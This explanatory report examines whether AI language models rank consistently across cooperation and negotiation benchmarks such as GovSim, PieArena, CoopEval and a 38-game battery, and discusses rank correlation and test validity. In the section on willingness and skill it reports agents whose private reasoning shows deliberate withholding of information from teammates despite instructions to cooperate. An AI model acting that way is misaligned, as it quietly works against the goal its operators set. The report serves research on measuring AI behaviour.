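# Do AI models rank the same across different cooperation and negotiation benchmarks?

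## Cooperation tests for AI models and how their rankings are compared

Cooperation benchmarks are games, simulations and bargaining exercises that measure how AI language models behave toward others whose interests partly conflict with their own. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 third of 25 models on cooperation. Yet in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model negotiating a job offer created less joint value than pairs of business students did.

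Whether these two results contradict each other depends on what each test has a model do and which behavior it counts. Here, "suite" means a published benchmark with its own tasks, prompts, opponents and scoring, and "battery" means a suite in which the same models play many different games. Most of the games come from experimental economics, and models play them in text. A program sends the model the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a request for the next move, then reads the move from the reply and calculates the payoffs. Affonso labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so that the labels don't hint at which choice is the friendly one.

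### The games and their scores

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two players choose at the same moment, and in Affonso's standard version they earn these points (the row player's come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
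| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both defect, they get 1 point each, but they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Models are usually scored by their cooperation rate, the share of their decisions that are cooperative.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version in which each player in effect holds one unit and either keeps it or puts it in a common pot. Each contributed unit grows to one and a half, which all three players split equally, whether or not they contributed.

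| Other contributors | You contribute | You keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A player always earns half a unit more by keeping the unit, even though three contributors earn 1.5 each and three keepers earn only 1. The score is the amount contributed. Affonso lets four players each give 0 to 10 tokens, and varies whether each player gets back 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 per token given. The giver therefore loses 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7 on each token. To turn graded contributions like these into a cooperation rate, somebody has to decide how many tokens count as cooperating.

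In a commons game the players draw on a resource that grows back. *GovSim*, the simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced, has a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each player picks a monthly catch, and the fish that remain double by the end of the month, up to the lake's capacity. Five players and twelve months are the standard setting, and the arithmetic is unforgiving:

| Tons of fish | Each takes 10 | Each tries to take 15 |
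|---|---|---|
| Start of month 1 | 100 | 100 |
| After the catch | 50 | 25 |
| Start of month 2 | 100 | 50 |
| After the catch | 50 | 0 |
| Total catch over the year | 600 | 125 |

The main score is the survival of the resource, often reported alongside total catch and efficiency, which compares the catch with the most that the lake could sustain. Papers measure survival differently. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the survival rate is the share of runs that last to the final round, while *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports the number of rounds survived as a percentage of twelve. A model whose lake collapsed in the last month of every run would score 0% on the first measure and 92% on the second.

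The trust game has two unequal roles, investor and trustee. In Affonso's version, the investor has ten tokens and sends any number of them to the trustee. The tokens sent are tripled, and the trustee then decides how many to return. If the investor sends 5, the trustee receives 15. Returning 7 leaves the investor with 12 and the trustee with 8, while returning nothing leaves the investor with 5 and the trustee with 15. An investor who expects nothing back should therefore send nothing. The amount sent is the usual measure of trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.

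In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 tokens and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The scores are the share offered and the rejection rate. A responder who cares only about tokens would accept an offer of 1, but people typically offer 40 to 50. They do this partly to avoid rejection. Affonso reports that people typically give only 20 to 30 in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer.

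In bargaining exercises, models negotiate through conversation instead of choosing from a fixed set of moves. Zhu and colleagues measure each side's gain from a deal as the deal's value to that side minus what the side would get by walking away. The joint gain, or "total pie," is the sum of the two gains, and a side's share is its own gain divided by that sum. Single-issue bargaining is usually about price. If a buyer will pay up to 100 and a seller will accept as little as 80, every price in between yields a joint gain of 20. The price affects only how that gain is split. At 95 the seller gets three quarters of it, and at 85 one quarter.

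This changes when a negotiation covers several issues, because the parties may care about them unequally. Suppose a job offer leaves the start date and the place of work open. An early start is worth 6 to the employer, and a late one is worth 2 to the candidate. Working at the head office is worth 2 to the employer, and working from home is worth 6 to the candidate.

| Deal | Employer | Candidate | Joint gain |
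|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, head office | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Late start, head office | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Late start, home | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Halfway on both issues | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Early start, home | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Moving from the halfway deal to the last deal makes both sides better off. Negotiation teachers call this value creation (enlarging the joint gain), as opposed to value claiming (taking a larger share of it). The halfway deal is fair and amicable but wastes a third of the available value, so two very agreeable negotiators can do badly on joint gain. Zhu and colleagues score value creation as the joint gain divided by the largest possible joint gain, so the halfway deal would score 0.67.

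### Opponents: scripts, copies and other models

A model's cooperation rate also depends on the other player. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is a simple form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating after the other player cooperates and defecting after they defect. Over ten rounds, the same strategy cooperates 100% of the time with a copy of itself and 10% of the time with a player who always defects.

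Test suites choose a model's opponents in three ways. Some use fixed scripts, such as tit-for-tat or "always defect," so that every model faces the same opponents. Others use self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes this setup in *GovSim*, where five copies of one model share a lake. In cross-play, different models play each other, and Tewolde and colleagues run every possible match-up of their six models. A single suite may combine these methods. Affonso tested 16 mostly cheaper models with all three, but nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, played only against the scripts.

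The choice of opponent limits what a test can measure. When a model bargains against itself, the two shares add up to the whole, so its average share across both roles is one half however hard it bargains, and only the joint gain is informative. Zhu and colleagues therefore use self-play (which they call "mirror-play") to measure value creation and cross-play to measure value claiming. Each cross-play result depends partly on the partner, so they estimate a skill score for each model from all its matches, correcting for who spoke first and which role had the easier position.

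### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different suites come in different units: percentages, months, tokens, fractions of a pie. Ranks put them on a common footing. Spearman's rho is a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two orderings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if knowing a model's place in one is no help in guessing its place in the other. Without ties the formula is

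rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Here are five invented models on a prisoner's dilemma and a fishing game:

| Model | Cooperation rate | Rank | Months survived | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 9 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 55% | 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
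| C | 40% | 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 25% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so rho = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 21 of those would give a rho of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would produce agreement at least this strong about one time in six.

Rho ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a lead of one percentage point counts as much as a lead of forty. This makes rho unstable when several models have nearly the same score. Ties are common in commons games, where many models may let the lake collapse in every run. Tied models share the average of their ranks, and rho is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks.

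Before rankings can be compared, somebody has to decide which end of each scale is the cooperative one. A high contribution is clearly cooperative, but a large share in a negotiation could mark either a selfish negotiator or merely a capable one. A more cooperative model can even earn fewer points. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play each dilemma once, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the only one of the six that still cooperated with any regularity, and it earned the least. A high rho between two well-chosen scores would be a sign of convergent validity, the degree to which different tests of the same trait agree, but only if the tests do measure the same trait.

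### Willingness, skill and strategy

A "cooperative" score can reflect at least three things. One is willingness to sacrifice for others. This is easiest to see in a dilemma that the players meet only once, because nobody can return the favor later. In the table of points above, a player who cooperates gets 2 points fewer than by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 fewer if the other player defects. But Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points, so a model that defected was also following instructions.

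Skill at finding joint gains is another matter. The negotiator who discovers that the early start should go with working from home needs to work out what the other side wants and to do some sums, and need not give up anything. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built an experiment that pulls skill and willingness apart. Ten copies of a model each hold pieces of information that the others need to finish tasks. Sending a piece costs the sender nothing, and the instructions are to cooperate and maximize the revenue of the whole group. In one variant software makes all the requests, and the agents only decide whether to answer them. In another, software answers every request, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and hand in finished tasks. The figures are tasks completed, as a percentage of perfect play:

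| Model | Software asks (willingness) | Software answers (skill) | Ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 89.2 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4 | 25.6 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.1 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.6 | 95.3 | 38.6 |
| o3-mini | 17.2 | 92.1 | 50.4 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 16.9 |

OpenAI's o3 is nearly perfect at asking and finishing but ranks last at sharing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but cannot organize its own work. Rho between the willingness and skill columns is −0.48. Eight models are too few to distinguish that from zero, but it gives no evidence that more willing models are also more skilled, even within one environment with one set of instructions.

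The separation is probably less clean than the column labels suggest. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, and its group finished half of the possible tasks. With software asking, output fell to 17%. Unwillingness alone does not easily explain this drop, since the model had nearly always helped before. The software requests every missing piece in every round, and some models may handle the volume badly. However, Yadav and colleagues read the agents' private reasoning and found explicit decisions to hold information back, so withholding is at least part of the cause.

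The third ingredient is strategy, which means cooperating now to gain more later. A player who expects to meet the same partner again can lose more from retaliation than they gain from a single defection. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, compared how the same person played a prisoner's dilemma when the partners would meet again and when they would not. They concluded that the most common motive for cooperating in repeated games is strategic. Language models also respond to repetition. The six models tested by Tewolde and colleagues were told to maximize their own points in both single and repeated games. They averaged 0.07 in single games and 0.59 in repeated ones, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation.

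The last round of a game of known length can help distinguish strategic cooperation from willingness to cooperate, because cooperating can no longer influence later rounds. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 still cooperated 56% of the time in the last round. Claude's result looks like willingness, but Affonso points out that a model may also keep cooperating because it is not inclined to reason backward from the final round. In that case, a gap in strategic reasoning would be mistaken for willingness.

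Commons games don't separate the three. *Cooperate or Collapse* notes that even a purely selfish player has to limit its catch to maximize its long-term reward. A model that takes only its ten tons may want to leave fish for the others, or may have worked out that emptying the lake would reduce its own later catches. If it does empty the lake, it may be greedy or may have miscalculated how the fish stock doubles.

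## What agreement or disagreement between rankings would show

If the models that keep the lake stocked in a fishing simulation also cooperate most in the prisoner's dilemma, the cause could be willingness to cooperate, skill, or wording shared by the two sets of prompts that nudges certain models toward cooperating. Any of these could produce the same rank correlation (rho). Psychologists faced this problem long ago with personality and intelligence tests, and their methods also apply to AI models, but the small number of models is a serious limitation. Psychologists can test thousands of people, while Tewolde and colleagues compared six models and Affonso compared 25.

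### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske's classic 1959 psychology paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait being measured with a procedure that could also be used to measure other traits. Both affect the score. For example, a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma depends on how cooperative the model is and on how it handles payoff tables, neutral letter labels and scripted opponents. The part of the score that comes from the procedure is called a method effect.

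A good test of cooperation should agree with other tests of cooperation (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with tests of other things (discriminant validity). Researchers often forget the second requirement. Campbell and Fiske give the example of an old test of "social intelligence" whose subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was separate from mental alertness. If a cooperation benchmark tracked mathematics scores as closely as it tracked other cooperation benchmarks, there would likewise be little reason to think that it measured a separate ability to cooperate.

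How much an agreement proves also depends on how different the two tests are. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, where reliability is agreement between maximally similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. Agreement between two prisoner's dilemmas with slightly different payoffs is close to reliability, while agreement between a prisoner's dilemma and a free-text negotiation is much closer to validity. By this standard, some existing comparisons of AI models are weak. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to models' answers to personality tests, but it tested convergent validity by comparing one personality questionnaire with another.

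### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

If two methods measure only one trait, a correlation between their results could come from the trait or from something else the methods share. If a single method measures several traits, they could correlate because they are related or because they were measured the same way. To separate these explanations, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table.

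Take cooperation and bargaining toughness (holding out for a large share) as the traits, and matrix games and free-text dialogue as the methods. Every model then takes four tests, against the same partners:

- **Cooperation, game:** the cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Toughness, game:** two players each demand 40, 50 or 60 out of 100 points at the same moment, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. The score is how often the model demands 60.
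- **Cooperation, dialogue:** two models talk over a joint project, and each then decides how many hours to give to it. Each hour costs the giver more than the giver gets back, but benefits the pair. The score is the number of hours.
- **Toughness, dialogue:** two models haggle over a price. The score is the model's share of the joint gain.

The matrix has one row and one column for each test, and each cell holds the correlation between two tests across all the models:

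| | Cooperation, game | Toughness, game | Cooperation, dialogue | Toughness, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation, game** | Reliability | | | |
| **Toughness, game** | Same method only | Reliability | | |
| **Cooperation, dialogue** | Same trait only | Nothing in common | Reliability | |
| **Toughness, dialogue** | Nothing in common | Same trait only | Same method only | Reliability |

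Campbell and Fiske wanted the "same trait" correlations to be clearly above zero and higher than those between tests that share neither trait nor method. Ideally, the "same trait" correlations should also be higher than the "same method" ones. The traits should also relate to each other in the same way whichever method measures them. Here, the correlation between cooperation and toughness should be about the same in games as in dialogue.

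Real tests often fail these requirements. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reviewed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, which is closer to the question about cooperation, people's attitudes toward their fathers and toward their bosses correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which looks like a general attitude to authority. When researchers measured one attitude by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations fell to 0.19 and 0.08, so most of the apparent general attitude was a product of the interview.

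In 1959, Campbell and Fiske found that most matrices were incomplete, covering either one trait measured in two ways or several traits measured in one way. Research on cooperation in AI models is at a similar stage. Affonso's battery, for example, covers several games but measures behavior in only one way, by having the models choose moves. Affonso says nobody has tested whether the results carry over to negotiation in natural language.

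### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose that a single cause accounts for 64% of the variance in models' scores on each test, and that the rest is random noise. Each score then has a correlation of 0.8 with its cause (0.8² = 0.64). The expected correlation between two tests is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if they share a cause, and 0 if their causes are unrelated.

| What drives the scores | Cooperation in game and dialogue | Cooperation and toughness, same method | Cooperation and toughness, different methods |
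|---|---|---|---|
| One general disposition, unrelated to toughness | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| One general disposition that also softens bargaining | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Several separate dispositions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General capability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Method effects | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

A general cooperative disposition, meaning a single tendency that raises or lowers a model's cooperation in every setting, has to produce agreement between the game and the dialogue. It has two rows because people disagree about whether it would include soft bargaining. A cooperative model should also bargain softly if holding out for a high price is uncooperative, but if bargaining hard is just part of the job, toughness could vary independently of cooperation.

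If models instead have several separate dispositions, each test can give repeatable results that don't predict results on the others. A model might reliably return favors in repeated games while an unrelated habit determines how generous it is in conversation.

General capability is a serious rival explanation for agreement between rankings because it explains so much of the agreement between other benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks, and of 0.68 between those from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the "capabilities" that standard statistical models extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for the size of the AI model. Capability matters less on some other kinds of test,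 such as safety benchmarks, where *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found weak or negative correlations with capability. But planning helps in a commons game and inference helps in a negotiation, so capability could easily raise both scores.

The table assumes that capability raises cooperation and toughness alike. It might instead make models defect more and bargain harder. The capability row would then read 0.64, −0.64, −0.64, exactly like a general disposition that softens bargaining. No amount of cooperation data could separate the two, and researchers would need an outside measure of capability. They could then calculate a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two scores after removing what each shares with a third:

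r(AB without C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

If two cooperation scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.8 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.6 − 0.64) / 0.36 = −0.11, so they no longer agree. But this adjustment can remove too much. If the company with the most capable models also trains them most carefully to cooperate, controlling for capability would remove part of a real difference in how disposed the models are to cooperate.

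If test format affects the scores, tests of different traits will agree when they share a format, and tests of the same trait will disagree when they don't. For example, a model trained on a lot of game theory might give the textbook answer when it recognizes a payoff table, but act like a polite assistant in conversation. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the multitrait-multimethod matrix to language models, with paraphrases, assigned personas and translations of a prompt as the methods. The variation in a model's outputs is then split into trait, method and random error. If a model's answers change when the prompt is translated but not when it is paraphrased, the instability comes from the translation and is not a general trait of the model.

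Whether something counts as a trait or a method effect depends partly on the question. Campbell and Fiske noted that what one tester treats as a nuisance may be the trait another wants to measure, and Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, go further and give traits and methods equal standing. For example, agreeableness in conversation distorts a measure of general cooperation, but it may be what a company deploying a negotiating chatbot most needs to know about.

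### Traits that cause scores and indexes that add them up

What low agreement means depends on whether "cooperativeness" is a hidden variable that affects benchmark scores or a composite calculated from them. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) distinguishes between measures that reflect a hidden variable and measures that are only added together. In the paper's health survey, people's overall sense of their own health influences both how they rate it and how satisfied they are with it, so the two answers should correlate. But a researcher can also combine age, sex and race into one "demographic" variable. The parts of such a composite may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and the composite is still well defined.

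Bollen and Bauldry also describe a case in between. Education, income and occupational prestige all belong to the concept of socioeconomic status, but they help determine it rather than result from it, so they need not correlate either. Bollen and Bauldry suggest deciding which case applies by imagining a change in the hidden variable and asking whether all the measures would change with it.

A general cooperative disposition, if models have one, belongs with the sense of health. Strengthening it should raise a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, its contributions to a common pot and the number of fish it leaves in the lake. A "cooperation index" that averages three such scores is different. Here are two invented models:

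| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| G | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The average is correct for both models, but it poorly predicts what either will do in either game. If the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game disagree like this across many models, that would be evidence against the idea that one disposition drives behavior in both, because that idea implies a positive correlation. The index would still be valid, since an average doesn't require its parts to be correlated. It could be useful, for example, to a company that expects its model to face both situations equally often. But its meaning depends on which games it includes. Removing one game can reorder the models, whereas removing one of several good measures of a single trait would not change the trait or the relations among the other measures.

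In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 61.2% defined their target as a composite of several abilities, while 36.5% treated it as a single whole. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately.

High agreement does not prove a single cause, either. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence between the statistical regularity that test scores rise and fall together and the further theory that one underlying capacity causes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways AI models could come to show such a regularity. One deep ability may underlie many tasks, or developers may work on each ability separately because customers want them all. The benchmark scores look roughly the same in both cases.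 A developer could likewise train a model to share in games and, separately, to be considerate in negotiations, and the model would score high on both even though no general trait produced both scores. Epoch AI suggests checking with an unusual task that developers have not trained for, though outsiders rarely know what was in the training.

Some philosophers don't require a trait to be an inner cause of test scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the view that a trait must exist and cause the scores with the older view that a trait gets its meaning from its relations to other traits and to observable behavior. He prefers the older view for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess something like reasoning as an internal attribute. On this view, a researcher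 can speak of a cooperative disposition without locating it inside the model. The correlations still matter just as much, because a disposition that predicted none of the expected relations would have no meaning.

### Why an observed correlation can mislead

Campbell and Fiske give three possible reasons why two tests meant to measure the same trait disagree: neither test measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third would be evidence against a general cooperative disposition, but there are more mundane statistical explanations to rule out first.

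**Unreliable tests.** A model's choices vary from run to run, so a suite that plays each game a few times will rank models partly by luck. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another, and it therefore pulls correlations toward zero. The expected size of this attenuation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, their observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.44, so strong agreement would look moderate. With the same reliabilities, even two tests of exactly the same trait would correlate at only about 0.55. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way.

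If the noise is independent from run to run, four times as many runs of each test would raise the reliabilities to 0.80 and 0.86, and the expected correlation to 0.66. Researchers can also reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but only if they know the reliabilities. Such information is scarce. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Marsh and colleagues separate traits from measurement error with a more elaborate statistical model, but they demonstrate it on 18,047 cases, which is more than the number of AI models any researcher has.

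Method effects can make even a highly reliable score misleading. For example, if a phrase in the prompt makes a model defect, the phrase will probably have that effect on every run.

A test cannot rank models that all get the same score. Krakauer measures how well a benchmark discriminates by the spread of scores among models of the same period, and notes that the benchmark becomes less useful for this kind of analysis as the spread approaches zero. Cooperation tests can hit the floor as well as the ceiling, and the single-round dilemmas in *CoopEval* nearly hit the floor. If five of six models never cooperate, rho with another test depends only on where the sixth model ranks in that test. It is 0.65 if that model comes first and −0.65 if it comes last.

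**A narrow or wide choice of models.** The same thing happens to a lesser degree when researchers test only similar models. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across a broad set of models, and a study picks models whose scores on one test are half as spread out, the expected correlation drops to about 0.55. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlation matrices are hardest to interpret when the range is narrower for some traits than for others, because two correlations may then differ only because of the sample.

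A wide range has the opposite effect. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. A study that mixes old and new models may therefore find agreement between cooperation rankings that mainly reflects the models' ages.

Significance tests assume independent cases, and AI models are not independent. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors and that models are trained on overlapping text. Models from one company can also have similar patterns of scores. When Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability, it found a weaker second dimension on which the five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic and the five lowest all from OpenAI.

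Including several models from the same company can raise rho substantially. For example, two tests might rank twelve models, four from each of three companies. If both tests put the companies in the same order but order the models within each company at random, rho will average about 0.90, far above the 0.59 needed for significance with twelve independent models. But the tests agree only on the order of the three companies, which would happen by chance one time in six. Comparing models within each company avoids this problem but leaves very small groups.

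**Small samples.** The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives the rho that a study needs for significance. These are the values for a two-sided test at 5%, which counts strong agreement and strong disagreement alike:

| Number of models | Smallest significant rho (positive or negative) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.40 |

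With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal between two rankings can be statistically significant. Swapping two neighboring models in a perfect match lowers rho to 0.9, and chance produces a value at least that far from zero about 8% of the time. With four models, no result can be significant.

A result that is not significant is poor evidence that two tests disagree, because noise and a small number of models can together hide a real correlation. Once noise has reduced the true correlation of 0.8 to 0.44, it would be significant only about half the time in a comparison of about 21 models. With eight models and a rho of 0.4, the plausible values run from about −0.4 to 0.9, which covers both a strong general disposition and none at all. With 25 models and the same rho, the range is about 0 to 0.7.

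Large batteries of games run the opposite risk, that some rankings will appear related only by chance. Ten games make 45 pairs, and about two would pass the 5% test even if the rankings were all unrelated.

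## One battery of 38 games played by 25 models

Affonso's battery of 38 games, played by 25 models, is large enough to show whether the models that cooperate in one game also cooperate in the others. Earlier studies usually had only three to seven models and a few games. Affonso asks whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also trusts its partners and makes fair offers. But the paper gives a single average cooperation rate for each model and no correlations between games, so readers have to infer the answer from averages, ranges and a factor analysis.

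### The games and the models

The 38 games fall into eight categories:

| Category | Games | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (10) | Four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, commons dilemma, diner's dilemma, El Farol bar | Cooperation rate |
| Coordination (6) | Two battles of the sexes, two stag hunts, matching pennies, focal point | How often the two players' choices match |
| Fairness (3) | Ultimatum, dictator, paying to punish an unfair split | Share offered, rejection rate |
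| Trust (3) | Trust game, repeated trust game, wages exchanged for effort | Amounts sent and returned |
| Negotiation (3) | Simultaneous demands, alternating offers, three-issue negotiation | Share demanded |
| Competition (4) | Three auctions, dividing troops among battlefields | Size of bids |
| Strategic depth (5) | Two guessing games, two centipede games, a money-request game | Steps of reasoning ahead |
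| Risk (4) | Two games of chicken, two signaling games | Share of risky choices |

Seven of the ten cooperation games are versions of two games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas that differ only in their payoffs, and three are public goods games that differ only in how much each token returns. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7 points and the cooperator earns 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 each would earn by always cooperating, but they would score only 50% on cooperation.

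Two of the ten are not really social dilemmas. In the El Farol bar game, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go, and neither going nor staying home is clearly the cooperative choice. In the commons dilemma, each player can take up to 50 units from a stock of 100, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. Two players who take 35 each get the largest possible total, and neither can gain by taking more. The game is closer to bargaining over 70 units than to the fishing simulations, where restraint lets the stock regrow.

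Affonso planned five trials of each combination of game and opponent for the 16 mostly cheaper models, which played against scripts, copies of themselves and one another. The nine frontier models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, so Affonso ran them only against scripts, with one trial per combination. The frontier models account for 3,937 of the 51,906 trials. Only 7,668 trials, about 15%, are cooperation games. Affonso used no system prompt (standing instructions that set a model's role or goals) and did not run the planned variations in cover story, goal and assigned personality at scale, so the results provide little evidence about how much the rankings depend on wording.

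### A wide spread in cooperation and a narrow one in coordination

Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso labels these as prisoner's dilemma rates in one figure, but describes them in the table of results as averages across all ten cooperation games.

The broad order of the models is reliable, but many neighboring places are not. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 (64% to 79%) and fourth-placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62% to 76%) overlap, as do those for the models in fifth to tenth place. Across all 25 models, however, sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the printed rates, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.98 for this particular mix of games and opponents. Random noise in the average rate would therefore be a poor explanation if another suite ranked the models very differently.

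Coordination scores are much closer together, from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso compares the spreads using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, it is about 0.52 when calculated from the printed rates. Affonso concludes that models share a strategic competence, probably learned from similar text, while each company's later training makes its models more or less cooperative.

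Part of the contrast comes from the scales. Two players who choose at random between two options will match half the time, so a coordination score rarely gets near zero, but a cooperation rate easily can. The coordination category also includes matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so competent opponents should match about half the time however good they are at coordinating. The "48-fold" difference in cooperation that Affonso highlights depends heavily on the lowest score. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the difference would have been 24-fold.

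Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the published cooperation rates support this only weakly. Grouping the models by company accounts for about 40% of the variance in these rates, while randomly sorting the 25 models into groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. The four frontier Claude models have similar rates, from 69% to 71.5%, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%.

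Much of the variation within companies is between generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3). The larger models don't follow these trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated at 48.4%, about twice the rate of GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated at 35.7%, about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. If a general cooperative disposition exists, it is specific to a model version rather than shared across a company's models.

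More reasoning is one possible cause of OpenAI's decline. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which tested seven model families in a public goods game, found that reasoning models become free-riders. But in Affonso's data, letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, somewhat more than its V3 model at 31.0%.

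### How the opponent's moves affect the score

Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's budget model, cooperated about 30 points less than the company's frontier models. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku also played against other AI models, including persistent defectors such as GPT-5 Nano, while the frontier models played only against scripts. How much this difference could matter depends on how each model responds to its opponent's last move.

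Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated right after its opponent cooperated, and how often it did so right after its opponent defected. The two rates sort the models into types:

| Type | After cooperation | After defection | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Over 60% | Under 10% | 10, including all six from Anthropic |
| Grudge-holder | Over 60% | Under 3% | 3, all Gemini 3 or 3.1 |
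| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40% | Lower than after cooperation, but outside the strict limits | 6 |
| Weak reciprocator | 20% to 40% | Lower than after cooperation | 2 |
| Unconditional defector | Under 20% | Under 10% | 3 |
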